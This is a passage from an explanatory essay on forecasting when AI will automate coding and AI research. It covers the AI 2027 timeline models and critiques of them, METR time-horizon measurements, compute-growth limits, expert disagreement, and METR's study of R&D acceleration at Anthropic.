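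In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) based the model behind *AI 2027* on this calculation and called it time-horizon extension. The model predicts when the superhuman coder (SC), a forerunner of the Automated Coder milestone, will arrive. A company with an SC could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

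Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, doubling about every 4.5 months. Lifland's median for the target horizon was ten work-years, while Jurkovic's was six work-weeks. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that slow down. Jurkovic gave these 50%, 40% and 10%. The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about a month because companies have better models internally than they have released, and speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research.

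### From ranges to a distribution

Few of these inputs are known exactly, so Lifland and Jurkovic gave most of them a range. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. They turned these ranges into a forecast with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and calculates the arrival date. After thousands of runs, the 10% date is the date by which AI has arrived in a tenth of them.

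Running the model once with every input at its median can give a date far from the median date. Suppose two obstacles must be overcome one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 1, 4 or 16 months. The median for each is 4 months, so the run at median inputs gives a total of 8 months. But the nine possible combinations take 2, 5, 5, 8, 17, 17, 20, 20 and 32 months. The median total is therefore 17 months, more than twice as long, because one long delay is enough to make the total long.

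The early end of the forecast depends on whether the obstacles tend to be easy together. The chance of finishing in two months is one in nine if their durations are independent, but one in three if they always take equally long. A modeller can therefore move the 10% date by changing this correlation, without changing any individual estimate.

This matters for the second April 2025 model, benchmarks-and-gaps, which Lifland gave more weight. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research engineering tasks. The forecaster estimates when AI will match the best humans on these tasks, then how much longer AI will take to overcome each remaining difference between the test and real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates. The table gives the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

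| What AI must still learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

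The simulation drew these gaps with a correlation of 0.7, on the reasoning that if one capability proves hard, the others probably will too. The correlation also makes it more likely that all prove easy, which brings the early end forward. The model's median dates were 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2025, 2025 and 2026.

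In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected that people are bad at listing what a task requires, and that forecasters who use this method keep finding new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. One reply was that the warning was fair, but that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from what superhuman coding needs. The row for "anything else" allows for missing gaps, but Lifland's median for it is 5.5 months, which is probably too short if the critic is right.

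### How corrections move the two ends

In May 2025 Lifland revised both models after feedback, much of it from a reader named Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the revisions affected the early and late ends of the forecast differently.

| Model | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Time-horizon extension, May | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
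| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April | December 2025 | December 2028 | After 2050 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |

The medians moved 18 and 15 months later, but the 10% dates moved only six and two months. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns, where further research effort yields less and less. This alone added 13 months to one median and eight to the other. It probably matters less in the fastest runs, because those finish before returns have had much time to diminish.

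In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that the code for the benchmarks-and-gaps model miscalculated how AI's speed-up of research grows on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, AI should have multiplied the pace of progress by 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. The error made the model's median date about nine months too early.

### A curve that reaches infinity

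The most detailed public criticism of these models came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, wrote out the equation behind the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes a fraction *α* less time than the last, the horizon after time *t* is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^*n*, with *n* = ln(1 − *αt*/*D*) / ln(1 − *α*)

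The horizon becomes infinite at *t* = *D*/*α*, which is 45 months after the start with the published values of *D* = 4.5 months and *α* = 10%. Changing the starting horizon or the target does not affect that date, because neither appears in *D*/*α*. The April model fixed *α* at 10% instead of giving it a range, although few inputs affected the result more.

A Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting horizon, the length of tasks AI can do at the start, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. The model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and its median was 2035, about ten years after the start.

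titotal acknowledged that a curve can be a fair approximation over a short period even if it breaks down later. The deeper objection was that the evidence did not favour this particular curve. The available measurements comprised 11 data points. titotal fitted the accelerating curve to them, and then a different one that also grew faster than exponentially. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A larger set of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, reached Jurkovic's target anywhere from mid-2026 to 2031, or never.

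Other objections concerned the write-up and the code. The runs labelled "exponential" also accelerated, because the model added the speed-up from AI research to them. The model used dates that the forecasters had entered for when AI would master RE-Bench, instead of the curve its authors had fitted to the benchmark's scores. Most of Jurkovic's distribution was earlier than that curve suggested. Team members had also circulated a graph as the forecast, although it did not come from the model.

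Lifland replied in June 2025, also on Kokotajlo's behalf. They acknowledged several of the mistakes, including the misleading graph, and paid titotal a $500 reward. They defended using judgement where data are lacking and still thought acceleration plausible, because going from a 100-year task to a 1,000-year one may require few new skills. That argument is weaker for short tasks, so Lifland and Jurkovic warn on their page that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of acceleration. The revised model accounts for this by making acceleration more likely as the horizon grows.

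This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test, but it confirms that the probability of acceleration is a judgement about task lengths that AI has not yet reached. Lifland also pointed out that ruling out acceleration, the most criticised assumption in his revised model, while keeping everything else the same makes a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely but leaves the chance above 10%. The model's 10% date would therefore still fall before the end of 2027, though that result depends on its other assumptions.

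The full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), appeared in December. It estimates that the corrections from titotal and Johnson together push the time-horizon median with Lifland's inputs back by more than two years, from August 2027 to November 2029. The reply still rejects the claim that the model was bad, arguing that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone and that intuition combined with a model is better.

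### One model, then three anchors

The AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2025), an audio edition of the launch post, lists the model's three stages: automating coding, automating research taste (the judgement needed to pick worthwhile experiments), and an intelligence explosion. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old ones, largely because it modelled less help from AI before that point.

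The AI Futures Model also works with effective compute, which combines the compute used in training with improvements in algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs and when the leading company will have it. At first, this requirement was estimated from time horizons, so the old disagreement about acceleration remained. These models use time-horizon measurements from the research organisation METR. METR's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one parameter could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Having fewer parameters makes a model easier to check but leaves out mechanisms that may matter.

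By August 2026 the AI Futures team shared some of this dissatisfaction. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement and gave the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no speed-up, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the present uplift is *U*₀ and an Automated Coder corresponds to *U*, the wait is

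*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table keeps his required uplift, varies the other two inputs and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Wait | Arrival |
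|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 4 | 2 months | 5 months | January 2027 |

Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly a lower bound on the present uplift. The figure of 4 is the average estimate in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate the uplift. In earlier surveys the excess had doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. His 10% date for the Automated Coder was January 2027. In this simple version, that date requires roughly the last row's assumptions, that the staff's estimate is correct and the uncorrected trend continues. A lower required uplift would also make the date earlier, and the full model adds acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

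The revenue method, which is less direct, relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, and the model calculates when capabilities will reach the corresponding level. Lifland and colleagues recognised that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, and they assumed that revenue growth would slow.

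With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as some reason for greater confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he supplied all the inputs and the methods share a model of how fast effective compute grows. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs but admitted that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

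### Adjusting what the model gives

A simulation's range covers uncertainty about its inputs. It cannot cover the possibility that the model itself is wrong, so forecasters usually adjust its output before they publish an all-things-considered forecast. In August 2026 the three authors' forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
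| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10% dates were only five months apart, compared with more than two years for their medians and 40 years for their 90% dates. The 10% dates were close partly because neither could be earlier than the forecast itself. Lifland's was still about twice as far from the time of the forecast as Kokotajlo's.

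Kokotajlo changed his model's output least. He narrowed the distribution slightly because the three methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for the model's possible flaws. He had done the same in 2025, when he forecast a superhuman coder for 2030 although his model gave December 2028, and he thought the later date had held up better. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model was better tested.

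Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%. This adjustment can be treated as a chance *w* that the model is badly wrong and the milestone is much further away, which multiplies every earlier probability by 1 − *w*. If *w* is one-seventh, 70% becomes 60% and 90% becomes 77%, close to Halstead's figures. The same adjustment turns 10% into 8.6%, so the new 10% date is the one by which the model gave 11.7%. That date is only slightly later if the curve is rising steeply. General distrust of the model therefore moves the late dates by years and the early dates by much less. To move the 10% date far, a forecaster needs a specific reason to doubt the model's fastest runs.

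In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters moved their model's dates for superhuman coders about a year later, taking the 10% date from 2026 to 2027 and the median from 2032 to 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* attributes the change to the possibility that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or AI companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their priority.

Lifland and colleagues found that they had never settled whether their forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI, so in August 2026 they decided that all of them would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone comparing Kokotajlo's 10% date with FutureSearch's therefore has to allow for the chance of a slowdown, as well as for the difference between the two milestones.

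## Why do many forecasters not rule out the next few years?

A forecaster needs far less evidence to put the 10% date a few years away than to put the median there, which requires an even chance of arrival by then. One fast path with a modest chance of being real can be enough for the 10% date. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance that current methods lead directly to transformative AI, and a 40% chance that, if they do, they get there within three years. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, even if every other path would take a century.

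To place the 10% date beyond the next few years, a forecaster must be at least 90% confident that no fast path will succeed in that time. If three independent paths each have a 4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 11.5% (1 − 0.96³). Forecasters who lack that confidence usually cite the measured trend in AI's abilities, the speed at which companies are adding computing power, or disagreement among experts.

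### The trend in time horizons

The best-known argument extends a trend and has four premises:

- The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every few months for several years.
- It will go on doubling at about that pace for a few more years.
- At some length of task, AI can take over most of the work of AI research.
- Success on test tasks carries over to that work.

METR's time horizons are the main evidence for the doubling. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the time they need as its measure of difficulty. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs at each, and METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

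*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

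The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last value is based on a newer set of tasks and comes from a report by The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent growth has been faster, but the measured pace depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new suite, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend steeper. According to Faisal, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, by November. At that pace, a horizon of one work week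 would become one work-year in about 20 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, concludes that at least one of three things must be true: AI can master these benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI is on course for the late 2020s. A forecaster can therefore rule out the next few years only if they are very confident that the benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI or that the pace will soon slow.

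### Where the measurements run out

A test can measure a model only if it includes tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon, 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR also had few long tasks, and it had often estimated how long they take people instead of timing anyone. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on anyway. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

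METR responded with a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Noise in the latest horizon measurement affects a forecast less than an error in the doubling time does. If the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date moves by one doubling time, which is less than four months. If the doubling time were actually seven months, going from a work week to a work-year would take 40 months instead of 20.

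Even people who know these weaknesses well have underestimated the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median), with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why those numbers felt much too conservative to her within two months. A time horizon of a work week by November would be at about the 80th percentile of her January forecast, though the change of task suite makes the comparison inexact.

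### Succeeding half the time

An AI agent that fails half its tasks is useful only if someone can easily spot the failures. Forecasters who expect AI to work without much checking therefore prefer the 80% horizon. In the formula above, the success rate is 80% at a task length of *H* × 4^(−1/*k*). If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

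The 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace as long as *k* stays constant. METR finds that their trends have been very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* disagreed, because they thought the 80% horizon had returned to a slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 while the 50% horizon kept accelerating. One reader suggested that noise had inflated the newest 50% values, and some METR staff suspected the same.

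### Comparing the benchmark with real research

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and a computer could score every task in the suites before November. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks involve no other people or agents, that mistakes on them seldom carry a penalty, and that METR timed too few people from too narrow a group. He concludes that the graph gives forecasters almost no information about whether AI will replace human workers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that METR's 2025 study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

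METR accepts much of this. Its contractors start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need far less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas outside software, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

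Until 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could check how well the benchmark matched the companies' own research. Then OpenAI and Google released figures on how often their agents complete tasks for staff. In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with the benchmark trend in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026). He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools.

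For comparison, Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of five points had corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its real figure. Forecasters had expected some gap because METR's contractors may take up to ten times as long as an expert on the project, but they hadn't expected one this large.

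A constant gap would delay the forecast less than these ratios suggest, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly. A stronger reason to doubt early dates is his claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, which allow a rough check. The horizons in the table come from drawing the type of curve METR uses through those two points, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint.

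| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. The October curve is also flatter, so a small error in either success rate would change these figures a lot. But they are consistent with Naam's account, and they suggest that he and the forecasters he criticises are partly describing different things. Agents have become much better at long tasks, which they still often fail, but not much more dependable on short ones.

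Some of the gain may not be progress, since OpenAI's researchers had changed which tasks they give to agents, as the company warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

### Work that is easy to check

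Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own experiments in early 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times longer. He thought public models had a horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks.

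Greenblatt attributes this to AI's ability to write its own tests for this kind of work and then keep changing the program until it passes. A bad decision does little harm because the tests expose it. In two of his projects, each of which might take people 3 to 30 years of labour, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with little help. It did much worse on an AI research problem where people had already made the easy improvements. There it made somewhere between a few days and a little over a week of progress, mainly because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas.

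Greenblatt also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. OpenAI's October figures imply a much larger gap, about two hours compared with a work week. The employees' familiarity with their own projects may explain some of the difference, but his estimate now looks too optimistic.

The dispute therefore depends on how much of AI research is easy to check. Greenblatt thinks most of it is not. Running large experiments is expensive, and deciding which ones to run takes judgement, which he sees improving more slowly than other skills. METR's November tests are consistent with his view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did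 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, Greenblatt roughly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. His forecast mostly leaves out aggressive government action to slow development. He thought AI was probably at least several years from matching the best researchers' judgement at the current pace. But he might be wrong, and AI might compensate for weak judgement with huge amounts of low-cost, checkable work. A forecaster can therefore accept the main objection to the trend argument and still put the 10% date well before 2029.

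### Growth that has to slow down

AI has improved largely because companies have used more computing power, and they cannot keep increasing it at the present rate. If transformative AI requires some unknown amount of computing power, it is more likely to arrive in a year of fast growth than in a later year of slow growth.

*METR Time Horizons* puts the historical growth in compute at three to four times a year and says that continuing this growth beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If compute for the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year and the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as in Cotra's 2020 report, spending has to grow about 2.65-fold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest run in five years would cost about $130 billion, and the largest in seven years would cost more than $900 billion.

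This pattern can produce an early 10% date together with a very late median. Suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AI needs up to 20 more tenfold increases in effective compute and gives each increase a 5% chance of being the one that suffices. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. If that lasts three more years and growth then slows to tenfold every five years, the forecast looks like this:

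| Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 38 | 50% |

The 10% date is two years away and the median date is 38 years away. The result is sensitive to the range. If the forecaster spreads the same probability over 40 tenfold increases in compute, the chance by year three is 7.5% and the 10% date moves to year eight. A forecaster can use fast growth in compute to estimate when arrival is most likely, but still has to judge how much compute is enough, or whether any amount is.

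Forecasters also disagree about when the slowdown will begin. *METR Time Horizons* expected it in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies divide their compute. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, began as a small share of that compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their data centres. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as total compute, and time horizons might return to doubling every seven months. In a note to his 2026 forecast, Greenblatt expected growth in compute to start slowing within about three years, because factories reach their limits or investors hesitate. He already saw signs of a memory chip shortage. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes the speed of the AI boom partly to the large chip industry that already existed when ChatGPT appeared, and companies can draw on that spare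 capacity only once.

By November, METR's measurements had not shown the slowdown predicted for 2026. A METR study of Anthropic also found no evidence of significant limits on compute, data or algorithms within the next 12 months, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development). METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the limits had changed several times during the study.

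A stronger objection is that progress may depend less on compute than the argument assumes. Time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 although compute growth did not speed up, which suggests that better methods produced much of the gain. The METR study also states with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. If methods can keep improving after compute slows, perhaps with AI's help, the yearly chance of arrival need not fall so sharply after 2030. This possibility weakens the case for a very late median more than it weakens the case for an early 10% date.

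### What disagreement among experts implies

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord notes that informed people have watched the same evidence for years and still give very different dates. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, while others give medians in the 2040s. These people come from different fields, and Ord doubts that any one person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that nearly everyone outside it is mistaken. But Ord points out that when equally well-informed people disagree, the other person is right half the time. He concludes that everyone should hold a broad distribution, with real weight on both early and late dates.

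A little deference is enough to produce an early 10% date this way. A forecaster who gives Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve a weight of one-fifth puts the 10% date at the end of 2030, even if everyone else puts the probability by then at zero.

The obvious worry is that these experts are not independent. Nikola Jurkovic, who helped to write the forecast behind *AI 2027*, is also a contributor to METR's November update. Cotra works at METR too, and the AI Futures Project builds its models on METR's data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reprinted a curve by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and said that it pretty much matched his own uncertainty. Ten forecasters who share sources give much less evidence than ten who don't. If the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, then averaging *n* forecasters reduces error only as much as averaging

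*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

Shared sources are a good reason not to judge a forecast by how many people hold it, but they do not justify a narrow distribution. If the early camp and its critics all rely on METR's graph, a flaw in the graph could mislead all of them, so an outsider should be less certain. Both camps have moved towards earlier dates in recent years, which Ord takes as a sign that they respond to evidence. They could also be copying one another, and the movement alone does not show which explanation is right.

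Selection is a more serious problem for the early dates, because it probably tilts published forecasts towards short timelines, as it does surveys of AGI specialists. A forecaster can correct for this by giving the early camp, represented here by Kokotajlo's curve, less weight. With a weight of one-third, and again assuming no early probability from anyone else, the 10% date falls in early 2029. Halving the weight to one-sixth moves it to about the middle of 2032. It moves beyond 2050 only if the forecaster cuts the weight to about one-ninth and still assumes that nobody else sees any chance before then.

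Ord's argument shows that forecasters should give the early camp some weight unless they have a specific reason to think that camp is wrong. How much weight each camp deserves depends on who counts as well informed, which the argument does not settle.

### A median of 2045

Ege Erdil, who has worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, is Ord's example of someone with long timelines. His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

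The evidence from 2026 is also consistent with a later date. AI systems may get better at tasks whose results can be checked without gaining judgement, in which case the benchmark trend mostly measures progress on the easier part of the job. If growth in compute slows around 2030 with the harder part unsolved, further progress would have to come from gradual improvements in chips and algorithms, and another 15 years would be a reasonable guess. People also still supply most of the ideas in AI research. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra.

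A forecaster who relies on this case has to expect the gap in judgement to last, but there are some signs that it is narrowing. One of the same group of researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. Agents still fail most of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, but their success rate nearly tripled in seven months.

A forecaster with a late median can also have an early 10% date. In 2023 Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo each drew a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord notes that all three curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched over different periods, and overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. Since then Erdil's dates have moved earlier and Kokotajlo's later.

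Ord's own curve shows roughly how much early probability that shape allows. His 10% date is 3 years away and his median is 12 years away, so the 10% date comes a quarter of the way to the median. Erdil's median was about 20 years away in 2025. If his curve has the same proportions, his 10% date is around 2030. His median is about 15 years later than Kokotajlo's in early 2026, but his 10% date would be only about three years later, although the two forecasts concern slightly different milestones.

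## Could AI that speeds up AI research bring the date closer?

Most trends that forecasters extend come from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI takes over much of that work, progress could speed up, and the earliest plausible dates would move closer. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence on this beyond the AI companies' own statements. In an 11-week study of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

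### How the loop works

The feedback argument has three steps:

- AI does part of the research, so a company finds more improvements each month.
- The next, better model therefore arrives sooner.
- That model does more of the research, or does it better, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

AI could help with research without setting off a lasting acceleration, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more work to find. Research keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds it up enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

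A simple model makes this condition exact. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its research ability takes *f* times as much work as the doubling before. Suppose also that a doubling of ability multiplies research output by 2^λ, where λ is 1 if labour is the only thing that matters and lower if research also needs something else. The time per doubling then changes each time by a factor of

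*f* / 2^λ

If this factor is below 1, the doublings get faster.

Computing power for experiments is the most obvious input to research besides labour. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months. The last column assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally (λ = 0.5) and that experiment compute stays fixed.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings, labour alone | Time for five doublings, fixed experiment compute |
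|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 37 months | 68 months |
| 2 times | 60 months | 98 months if *f* were 1.77; 135 months at 2 |
| 2.5 times | 98 months | 254 months |

With labour alone, the loop strengthens in the first row, holds steady in the second and fades in the third. With fixed experiment compute, it fades in all three. The extra figure in the middle row measures how much the compute shortage slows the loop. With compute fixed, work that grows 1.77-fold per doubling slows the loop as much as 2.5-fold growth does when only labour matters. In practice companies keep adding compute, which helps sustain the loop, so the last column is a pessimistic case.

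The work that people still do also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people do a fifth of the original work at their old speed, research can go at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The gap in judgement between AI and the best researchers therefore matters more as AI speeds up the other work.

Even a forecaster who doubts that the loop will strengthen may have to move the 10% date much closer. Suppose a forecast without the loop follows a lognormal curve, with the 10% date 8 years away and the median 24 years away. The forecaster gives the strong loop a 20% chance and, if it happens, expects a 50% chance of arrival within two years and near-certain arrival within 18 years. The 10% date moves from eight years away to about two, because 20% × 50% is already 10%. The median moves only from 24 years away to about 18.

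AI that speeds up AI research would make AI more capable, so it would bring forward a date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI more directly than a date that requires half the population to be out of work.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on access that no outside group had described before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys and counts of the code employees merged. Anthropic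 withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval suggests. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. The judgement covers only tasks with clear goals and checkable answers.

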